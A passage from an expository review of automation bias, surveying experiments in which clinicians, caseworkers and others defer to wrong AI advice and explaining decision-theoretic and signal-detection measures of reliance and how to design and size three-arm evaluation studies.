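| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 cases | Correct ratings after wrong suggestions | 20–46%, against about 80% after right ones |
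| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half of images | Harmful switches, as a share of all assisted estimates | 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | About one decision in eight | Harmful switches, as a share of cases where only the physician was right | 35% |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Labels had no value | Gap in treatment between the two labels | 34 and 42 points |
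| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Loss in reasoning score over all six cases | 14 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | Wrong on all the conditions compared | Loss in correct treatment decisions compared with working alone | 12 points |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | About half of trials | Wrong advice followed, as a share of wrong advice | 8% and 18% |

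The percentage of all decisions that involve a harmful switch can hide how readily people defer to the AI. With interface A, the city's caseworkers made harmful switches in 7% of all claims, the same rate as the pathologists, but in 70% of the claims where a harmful switch was possible.

A rate per opportunity is fairer, but it still depends on how sure people were of their first answer. In practice rounds, the public sample identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while cadets identified 77%. The public therefore had less reason to stand by a first answer.

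People's behavior also depends on how often the system is wrong. In a review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong may therefore exaggerate the number of errors a good system would cause in practice, while underestimating how readily people would accept each piece of wrong advice.

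### Expertise, effort, time and training

Experience seems to reduce deference without removing it. After wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment rated more than twice as many cases correctly as the least experienced. Rosbach and colleagues' experts averaged 0.51 on a version of the weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate in full. The researchers' model predicts that experts with more than 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than those with under five, but only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience. The measure also counts movement towards correct advice, so experts could score lower by resisting advice in general, without being better at spotting wrong advice.

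People may also check advice more carefully when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) discusses ten studies that found automation bias. Five used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the subject. The three that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four further studies with experts on suitable tasks found none. The radiologists, however, were also experts doing familiar work, and they deferred heavily. The survey attributes much of the bias to a lack of incentive, but Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from paying a bonus for accuracy. A bonus may motivate people less than responsibility for a patient does.

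Beck and colleagues provide the best evidence on effort because they randomly assigned people to an easier or harder way of rejecting a suggestion. Their result suggests that a bank will catch fewer of its software's errors if loan officers must justify every disagreement with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on this experiment and adds that the extent of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

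The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathology experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, a rate of 7% in each condition. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but chance could easily explain the difference because the cases were so few and the errors so varied. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimates under pressure (0.54, compared with 0.48 without it), which is more reliable evidence of an effect. However, a countdown does not closely reproduce the time pressure pathologists usually face, which comes from a long queue of cases.

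None of these experiments isolated the effect of training. The physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice despite their course, so such training does not give full protection. It may have given some, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but they also differed in nationality and were studied three years later, when people had more experience with AI. Awareness of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act calls for, might therefore help, but neither study shows how much.

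Attitudes to AI predicted errors in the annotation experiment but not in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues. In that experiment, the AI's labels influenced treatment decisions about as much among physicians who rated the AI as unreliable as among those who rated it highly. Assigning sceptics to review AI output may therefore not reduce automation bias among doctors.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

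The most encouraging recent result comes from a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

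If this trial is comparable with the earlier one in Pakistan, in which errors lowered performance by 14 points, the cues recovered about half of the loss. Qazi and colleagues describe the cues as a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion from three other models. Its value depends on whether those models detect the error. Models may detect mistakes planted by researchers more easily than mistakes they would make themselves, and a mistake shared by all the models would get a green light.

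Showing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians judged that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one citation supported it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). Physicians also accepted right advice more often when they thought a citation supported it (76.9% versus 34.0%). The researchers did not assign citations at random, so some physicians may have been persuaded first and then read the sources generously. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that citations will protect users from a wrong answer that looks well supported.

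Explanations and confidence displays have a similarly mixed record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which covered these features. Of those 53, 38 reported that explanations or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. Some studies are in both groups, and their tasks and measures varied too much for these counts to show how often explanations help.

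Another option is to change when people see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, and physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. This agrees with Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's finding that designs that make people think first reduce over-reliance. But the radiologists and ECG readers in Cabitza and colleagues' studies were less accurate overall when they decided first, so a hospital that has its doctors decide first should check that they don't lose more from ignoring good advice than they gain from resisting bad advice.

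The most direct remedy is to hide the advice when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to hide, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. A system in use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, because the diagnoses would not yet be known.

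Even under these favourable conditions, hiding the wrong predictions only partly restored clinicians' accuracy. Clinicians who saw the message also left significantly more conditions untreated than when working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Failing to treat acute respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily, so hiding wrong predictions could leave patients worse off even if it raises accuracy. Researchers had mostly evaluated this approach by simulation, combining an AI's predictions with decisions that people had made without AI. In doing so, researchers assumed that the message has no effect, so the simulations could not have revealed the missed treatments.

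## Separating too much reliance from reliance on the wrong cases

An evaluator needs to know whether people follow the AI too often or follow it in the wrong cases, because the two faults call for different remedies. Making people decide before they see the advice tends to make them accept less of it, while a warning beside a doubtful recommendation is meant to change which recommendations they accept. Counting accepted errors doesn't distinguish the faults, because both increase the count. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, separates them using statistical decision theory, which compares people's choices with those that would give the best average results, given what people could know at the time.

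### One team, two diagnoses

Guo and colleagues start from a contradiction in how researchers interpret their experiments. People assisted by an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation, so they seem to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who examine the same decisions case by case attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

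A single caseworker in the city's test could produce both results by following the software in 150 of the 250 disagreements, chosen at random. The software is right in 60% of disagreements, so the caseworker takes its answer 90 times when it is right and 60 times when it is wrong, and keeps their own right answer in another 40 cases. With the 700 claims on which both were right from the start, that makes 830 right decisions. The software alone would have made 850, which points to under-reliance. But by the traditional formulas the caseworker accepts 73% of wrong advice and rejects only 7% of right advice, which points to over-reliance. A perfect user would also follow the software in 150 disagreements, but they would be the 150 in which it is right, so neither diagnosis is correct.

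The usual counts also treat all mistakes as equal. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as one case of over-reliance whether the person's own judgement was about as likely to be right as the AI's or much more likely. The second kind of mistake is far more important to prevent.

### What a perfect user would achieve

The framework first needs a payoff for every outcome. In the city's example, a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. It then defines the *reliance level* as the probability that the final decision is the AI's answer, given that the person first answered differently:

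reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

This is the switch rate under another name, 76% for interface A and 48% for interface B.

The next step is to imagine a perfect user who sees the claim and both answers, knows how often each side is right on similar claims, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. How well this user can do depends on the differences between claims. Suppose anyone can see whether a claim is typical, with one steady wage, or atypical, with several irregular sources of income.

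| Disagreements | Claims | Software right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Atypical | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 100 |

The *rational baseline* is the best score available without looking at individual claims. Always following the software gives 850 right decisions and always following the caseworkers gives 800, so the baseline is 850. The *rational benchmark* is the score of the perfect user, who follows the software on typical claims and the caseworkers on atypical ones, and gets 700 + 120 + 70 = 890 right. The difference of 40 decisions is the *value of rational complementation*, the most the city can gain by combining the software and the caseworkers instead of using the better one alone. The perfect user follows the software in 150 of the 250 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

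All 40 of those decisions depend on the visible feature. A perfect user who knew only the two answers would side with the software in every disagreement, because it is right in 60% of them, and would score 850 with or without the caseworkers.

The perfect user also accepts 80 of the software's 150 errors, or 53%. These include 30 typical claims on which the user gives up a right answer, and the 50 claims that the user and the software both get wrong. Interface B's over-reliance rate by the traditional formula is also 53%. Unless users could distinguish the claims more finely, they could not lower this rate without losing more right answers than they gained.

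### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

To separate the two faults, Guo and colleagues imagine a perfect user who has to accept the same share of the AI's answers as the real person did, but may choose which ones. This user starts with the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage and works down the list until the quota is used up. Guo and colleagues call the result the mis-reliant rational benchmark. It gives two losses, both measured as a share of the value of complementation:

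reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ value of complementation

discrimination loss = (best score at that level − actual score) ÷ value of complementation

Users of interface A took the software's answer in 190 disagreements. If they follow it that often, they do best by following it on all 150 typical claims and 40 atypical ones, which gives 874 right decisions. Users of interface B took its answer in 120 disagreements. At that number, they do best by following it only on typical claims, which gives 872 right decisions.

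| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (appropriate level: 60%) | 76% | 48% |
| Actual score | 850 | 860 |
| Best score at that reliance level | 874 | 872 |
| Reliance loss | 16/40 = 0.40 | 18/40 = 0.45 |
| Discrimination loss | 24/40 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 0 | 0.25 |

In the decision-theoretic sense, people over-rely when their reliance level is above the appropriate one and under-rely when it is below. Users of A therefore over-rely. Users of B under-rely, even though they accept 53% of the software's wrong advice.

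B's reliance level is closer to 60% than A's, but its reliance loss is larger. This is why the framework measures losses in payoffs instead of percentage points. B's users rejected advice 30 too many times on typical claims, where the software is right four times as often as they are. A's users accepted it 40 too many times on atypical claims, where their advantage over the software is smaller. If the AI and the person were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same expected payoff.

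Guo and colleagues calculate the best score separately for each participant and then average the scores. If half of the city's caseworkers always followed the software in disagreements and the other half followed it only 20% of the time, the average would be 60%, the ideal rate. But even if they chose the best claims on which to follow it, the first group would score 850 and the second 830, a reliance loss of 1.25. Losses can exceed 1 because people can do worse than the baseline.

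### What each loss suggests changing

A large reliance loss suggests that people misjudge how good the AI is overall, so Guo and colleagues propose telling them its accuracy on cases it was not trained on. A large discrimination loss suggests that people are not using the information that separates good advice from bad. The proposed remedies are designs that make them think first, better incentives, and explanations that show when the AI tends to be right.

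The city could check its records to see which types of claim the losses came from. If caseworkers can't distinguish good from bad advice within each type, the totals imply that users of A accepted the software's answer in 84% of disagreements over typical claims and 64% over atypical ones. They responded only a little to the type of claim, so the city might flag atypical claims and tell caseworkers that they are usually right when they disagree with the software on these. Under the same assumption, users of B accepted its answer in 72% of disagreements over typical claims and 12% over atypical ones. They already reject most of its answers on atypical claims, as they should, and mainly need to know how often it is right on typical ones.

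The reliance loss does not measure what the city would gain by adjusting reliance alone. Suppose a campaign persuaded B's users to accept 30 more of the software's answers, picked at random from the 130 they had been rejecting. Their reliance level would reach the ideal 60%, but 70 of those 130 answers were wrong, so their score would fall from 860 to about 858. Making A's users indiscriminately more sceptical would lead to about ten fewer right decisions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other. A manager who tried to raise B's lower trust score could therefore bring reliance closer to the ideal level and still make decisions worse.

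A reliance loss can also occur when people understand the AI's accuracy but weigh the outcomes differently from the researcher, as Guo and colleagues note in the version they published in 2024. A caseworker who thinks it worse to investigate an honest family than to overpay a claimant will reject more recommendations to investigate, and the framework will count this as under-reliance if both errors carry the same penalty.

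### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three experiments whose researchers shared their data. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people recruited online tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right 87% of the time. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people who saw its answers 61.9%, and people who also saw a statement of its accuracy 74.6%. Lai and Tan called how often people followed the AI "trust", and found that it rose along with people's accuracy.

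The reanalysis found that the AI alone outscored people with every display. It would also have outscored a perfect user who relied on it as often as they did. But the benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's own score, because people who are close to guessing have little to add. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. It could show people getting closer to the AI's accuracy, but it left them almost no room to exceed it.

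They also found that people who saw the accuracy statement had about the same reliance loss as people who saw the AI's answer with its most important words highlighted, but a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise when the AI was likely to be right. This is doubtful, because the statement gave the same 87% accuracy for every review. Lai and Tan found that people followed right answers significantly more often than wrong ones with only two displays, the one with the accuracy statement and one that highlighted words at random. Chance explains this pattern at least as well.

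*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks chosen because people and AI were about equally good at them. One task was 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot study 67%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either the AI or people working alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but it made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

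In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than the perfect user would, with and without explanations, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their scores and the benchmark was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Lowering people's trust in general would therefore have improved their scores by almost nothing, and Guo and colleagues recommend explanations designed to show when the AI is likely to fail.

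*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested a version of this idea. SHAP, a common explanation method, shows how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI's prediction. The paper's new method shows how much each feature contributed to what the prediction adds to the person's own judgement. In an online experiment, people who saw both explanations reduced their errors more, compared with working alone, than people who saw only the SHAP explanation. They also improved more when the AI had more to add to their own judgement, which an AI's accuracy alone does not measure.

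In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, 2021) asked lay people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. If that is right, deciding first changes how much advice people take but doesn't help them choose which advice to take, which would fit Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's results.

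However, the comparison is shaky because the people who saw the prediction from the start gave no first judgement, so the analysis has to estimate their reliance level. The same problem affects the other two experiments, where people also saw the AI's answer at once. The analysis replaces the missing first judgements with the answers people would be expected to give to each case.

### A simpler calculation from signal detection

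Signal detection theory offers another way to separate the two faults, and it needs neither payoffs nor a perfect user. It starts from the *hit rate*, how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and the *false alarm rate*, how often they switch when only they are right. With z as the function that converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are:

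discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means they tend to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it. Interface A has a d′ of 0.32 and a c of −0.68, while interface B has a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14. Like the framework, these values indicate that A's users are more inclined to accept advice and worse at telling right from wrong advice, but they don't measure how many correct decisions are lost to each fault.

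Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including data from all three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and show a strong tendency to reject advice. People lost about 14 decisions in every 100 by rejecting good advice and fewer than three by switching to bad advice.

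The more important fault differed between datasets. Berger and colleagues calculate that people judging the hotel reviews could have done much better just by accepting more advice. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive, people and AI were both right more than 80% of the time. Accepting more or less advice would have helped little on that task, and people needed to become much better at recognising the AI's errors.

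Because people are poor at this, Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids the problem. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the people given advice had no second person to consult. It also left more of the AI's errors uncorrected, because the second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers in disagreements. This could be a serious drawback where those errors do the most harm.

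### Conditions for using the framework

The two losses mean little if the payoffs are wrong. Suppose the software recommends investigating a typical claim that the caseworker would otherwise pay, and it is right in 80% of such cases. With equal penalties, the perfect user investigates. But if a wrongful investigation does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the perfect user pays the claim, and the appropriate reliance level falls. An evaluator has to set the payoffs before the test and tell participants what they are, although critics object that many real decisions have no agreed payoffs. Hullman argues in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) that many experiments define the task too loosely to be informative. Even in careful experiments, the payoffs given to participants can differ from those used in the analysis. Bansal and colleagues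 paid people for each right answer on the law school questions and added bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%, while the reanalysis counted only right answers.

The 2024 version of the framework also assumes that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's, but a later version assumes only that they could make one. The weaker assumption lets researchers analyse more experiments, but they then have to guess which final answers were changes of mind. The framework limits the perfect user to choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit estimates such as the size of an overpayment, where the best answer may lie between the two.

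The hardest requirement to meet is having enough data to know who tends to be right on which cases. A test with 100 claims instead of 1,000 would have about ten disagreements on atypical claims. The software might be right in three of them, but ten disagreements are too few to establish that caseworkers should prevail on such claims. When cases are as varied as hotel reviews, no two are the same, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they treat each case as unique, as if the perfect user already knew who was right. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and check on separate data that the groups are not too fine.

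The choice between these limits can change the diagnosis. If the perfect user knew who was right in each of the city's 250 disagreements, the benchmark would rise from 890 to 950. A's losses would happen to stay the same, but B's reliance loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.30 and its discrimination loss would double to 0.60. B's main problem would then seem to be poor discrimination instead of too little reliance, although no caseworker had behaved differently. Guo and colleagues used the upper limit for their main results, which might have exaggerated discrimination loss in the law school experiment. However, poor discrimination was still the main source of loss when they repeated the analysis with grouped cases.

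Dividing by the value of complementation can also mislead. If the city could gain only four correct decisions by combining caseworkers and software, instead of 40, then 16 correct decisions lost to reliance errors would appear as a loss of 4.0 instead of 0.4. An evaluator should publish the number of correct decisions each loss represents, along with the features used to group the cases.

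## Designing a test of people and AI deciding together

An evaluator's choices before a test begins can determine whether a system appears to help. A sensible order is to name the decision and the people who make it, define the right answers and the payoffs, choose the comparisons, select cases and participants, assign them at random, and plan the analysis before seeing any results.

### The decision, the right answers and the payoffs

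The city needs to test a decision specific enough to be right or wrong, such as whether to investigate a claim or pay it. It also has to state who decides, what else they can look up and how long they have, because the test should reproduce those conditions.

Establishing ground truth takes more work, because records of past investigations cover only claims that somebody found suspicious. A test based on them would leave out the problems everyone missed. The city could instead draw claims at random and ask experienced investigators to examine each one fully without seeing the software's recommendation. Investigators who saw it might adopt some of its mistakes, which the test would then count as correct.

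A right decision still scores one point and a wrong one scores nothing, although the city could instead weight errors by the harm they cause.

Participants may need to know their options, the possible outcomes, the scoring rule, and enough about how the evidence relates to the truth to estimate probabilities. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers cannot call people's decisions flawed unless those people had enough information to work out the best decision.

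Their example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate, and they see its confidence in each prediction. But they don't know how common delays are, or whether the confidence figure takes account of which answer the AI gave. Without this information, even a perfect reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay. If people who also see explanations follow more wrong advice, the researchers may report that explanations cause over-reliance, when participants had only guessed differently about the missing information.

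Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and involved uncertainty, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven scored answers by the same rule they used to pay people. Even this information was sometimes inaccurate, most often because researchers told participants how accurate the AI was on other data and then showed them cases where its accuracy differed.

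This standard is strict, and caseworkers rarely have a scoring rule in their daily work. But Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment that doesn't meet it can still show that advice raised accuracy. They object only to using such an experiment to claim that people decided badly. If the city just wants to know whether to buy the software, it should tell participants only what it plans to tell its staff, because extra information could lead participants to make better decisions than staff would.

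### Why the test needs three arms

A full test has three arms: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. Their scores give the two main results:

augmentation = score with AI − score of person alone

synergy = score with AI − higher of the two scores alone

The caseworkers alone are right on 80% of claims, and the software alone is right on 85%. The caseworkers are right on 85% with interface A and 86% with interface B.

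| Comparison | What the city learns | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against person alone | Whether the software helps caseworkers (augmentation) | +5 points | +6 points |
| Both against AI alone | Whether caseworkers improve on the software | 0 | +1 point |
| AI alone against person alone | Which of them sets the standard for synergy | +5 points | +5 points |
| Both against the better of the two | Whether the combination is worth more than either part (synergy) | 0 | +1 point |

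Without the AI-alone arm, a test can show a gain even when the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. The caseworker in the previous section who followed the software in a random 150 disagreements was right on 83% of claims. A two-arm test would show a gain of three points over the caseworker alone. The third arm would show that the caseworker's involvement lowered accuracy by two points compared with the software alone.

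Most researchers leave out the AI-alone arm. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. Comparing only the clinicians' scores with and without AI would have shown six apparent gains, two of them small enough to be due to chance, but missed the AI's higher average score.

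Leaving out the AI-alone arm can also make a good system look useless. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a chatbot failed to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone scored higher than they did. A hospital that saw only the physicians' scores might replace the chatbot, when the problem was how little physicians gained from using it.

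The AI-alone arm is usually easy to run, because the evaluator can run the software on the same cases. It is harder to construct when the AI advises on only part of a decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimated the result of always following the AI by sampling unaided clinicians' decisions that agreed with its advice. Such an estimate still includes human judgement about anything the advice leaves open. Even if the city would never let software decide claims by itself, the arm is worth including because it is needed to tell whether the caseworkers are improving the software's answers.

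A test for synergy can set the bar too high when the person and the AI are about equally good. Suppose both have a true accuracy of 80% and the city tests each on 100 claims. One will usually score higher by luck, and the higher score will average about 82%, which the combination then has to beat. Khosravi and Huo avoid this by comparing the combination with the person and with the AI separately, and requiring it to beat both.

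### Cases, people and working conditions

The share of wrong advice in a test can reverse its result. Researchers often add cases on which the AI is wrong, because otherwise they would see too few of its errors to study. If the city did this until half of the recommendations were wrong, the result could reverse even if caseworkers treated right and wrong advice exactly as before.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Person alone | AI alone | Interface A | Interface B |
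|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, as in ordinary work | 80% | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| 50%, in the altered test | 74.5% | 50% | 58.2% | 69.8% |

When half the advice in the test is wrong, instead of the real 15%, Interface A's gain of five points becomes a loss of 16, even though people behave the same way. The city can still use the extra errors if it reports accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, then combines the two figures in the real proportions of 85 to 15. Of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 separated their results this way. The correction assumes that people treat each recommendation as they would at work, which is doubtful if they notice that half the advice is wrong.

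The choice of participants affects the score for the person alone. Students who got only 60% of claims right could improve by 20 points with the software and still do worse than the software alone. An evaluator can't easily adjust for this afterwards. In Jackson and colleagues' review, nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. The city should recruit its own caseworkers, both new and experienced, and not just volunteers who like the software.

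Twelve of the 45 studies used a simulated AI, which lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong. This suits research on how people respond to errors, but an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than one the real product makes. The AI-alone arm also can't measure the real product's accuracy, because the researchers set the simulation's accuracy themselves. Only two of the studies took place in real clinical settings.

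Time limits should match the job and be the same with and without the software. If the city lets people take as long as they like, it should record how long they take. Airport officers using the fuller version of the face matcher spent about 18% longer on each case. If caseworkers did the same, some of their improvement might come from the extra time, and an office with a backlog might prefer to use that time to decide more claims.

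### How many decisions the test needs

With two independent groups, a standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two accuracy rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% two-sided test, in which two equally good arms would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, known as 80% power.

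The city needs about 900 decisions per arm to detect interface A's augmentation (80% against 85%), but about 19,400 per arm to detect interface B's synergy (85% against 86%). The second gap is a fifth as large, and the number of decisions needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

These figures assume that every decision is independent. Decisions by the same caseworker tend to be alike, because some caseworkers are more careful than others. The usual correction multiplies the total by a design effect:

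design effect = 1 + (cases per person − 1) × correlation within a person

With 50 claims per caseworker and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. The test of augmentation needs about 1,800 decisions per arm, from 36 caseworkers. The test of synergy needs about 38,500 per arm, from 770 caseworkers, which is more than most cities employ.

A correlation of 0.02 may be too low. The sepsis researchers planned for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4, but each of their clinicians saw only four cases, so the design effect was at most 2.2. If each caseworker judged 50 claims and the correlation was 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9, and the city would need 107 caseworkers per arm just to test augmentation. Recruiting more people and giving each fewer claims makes better use of the same number of decisions. Small samples are common in this field. Jackson and colleagues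 set a minimum of only 30 decision-makers, yet too few participants was still their most common reason for rejecting a paper after reading it in full. It ruled out 222 papers.

Comparing the caseworker's and the software's answers to the same claims reduces the number of claims needed. Caseworkers using interface B end up disagreeing with the software on 130 of 1,000 claims, and are right on 70 of these. They give the same answer as the software on the other 870, so those claims add no noise to the comparison. A paired analysis needs about 10,200 claims instead of 19,400, before any correction for clustering. Khosravi and Huo show that the number needed for such an analysis grows with the variance of the gain divided by the square of the gain, so the harder comparison determines the size of the study. Showing that caseworkers with interface B outperform the software takes about 40 times as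 many claims as showing that they outperform caseworkers working alone.

Before spending money on this, the city can check how much synergy is possible. By Guo and colleagues' method, a perfect user would be right on 89% of claims, so the city can gain at most four percentage points over the software alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared answers from people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini, a small language model. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The people and the AI answered separately, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to just 69.3%.

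If no affordable test can detect a synergy of one point, the city should decide how large a difference would change its plans. With 900 independent decisions per arm, the margin of error on the difference between interface A and the software would be about 3.3 points. A test of this size could rule out a large loss from involving caseworkers, but finding "no significant difference" would not establish that they add nothing.

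### Assigning people and cases at random

The simplest design assigns each caseworker at random to work with or without the software, but differences between caseworkers then add noise. A crossover design removes much of this noise by having each person work both ways, half starting with the software and half without. But people may remember claims they have already seen. Khosravi and Huo warn that such memories could have affected the studies they reanalysed, where some clinicians judged the same case more than once.

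The city can avoid the problem by giving each caseworker different claims in the two conditions, as long as it assigns the claims at random. The radiologists studied by Cabitza and colleagues also saw different scans in each condition, which left open whether one set was harder. If caseworkers must see the same claims twice, a separate group should judge them twice without the software, so that the city knows how many answers change without its help.

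A separate group that never sees the software is a safer person-alone arm than everyone's first judgements from the two-step protocol. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first judgement, which would make any gain from the advice look larger than it is.

The claims in the test are a sample, just as the caseworkers are. If 36 caseworkers all judged the same 50 claims, the test would produce 1,800 decisions, but the software's own accuracy would be measured on only 50 claims, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Adding caseworkers would not reduce that margin. Studies with many readers and many cases, which are common in radiology, need an analysis that allows for variation in both. The city could give each caseworker a different random selection from its 1,000 claims, with enough overlap to separate the effect of difficult claims from that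 of weak caseworkers.

Choosing at random which claims come with the software's advice, so that each person sees it on some claims and not on others, can bias a test's results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that the results are always biased if performance steadily improves or worsens as people see more advice. For example, if caseworkers gradually stop checking the software, those who see advice on half of their claims will develop the habit more slowly than those who see it on all of them, so the test will underestimate the eventual harm. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes in behaviour. They also cite a field experiment with a judge that found no such effect from earlier advice, though its researchers acknowledged that the test might have been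 too weak to detect one.

Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of advice at a given time into parts:

- The *global effect* compares people who have always had the advice with people who have never had it.
- The *immediate effect* compares people seeing advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have always had it with people seeing it for the first time. The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect.
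- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. A negative value means that using the software has made them worse at deciding alone.

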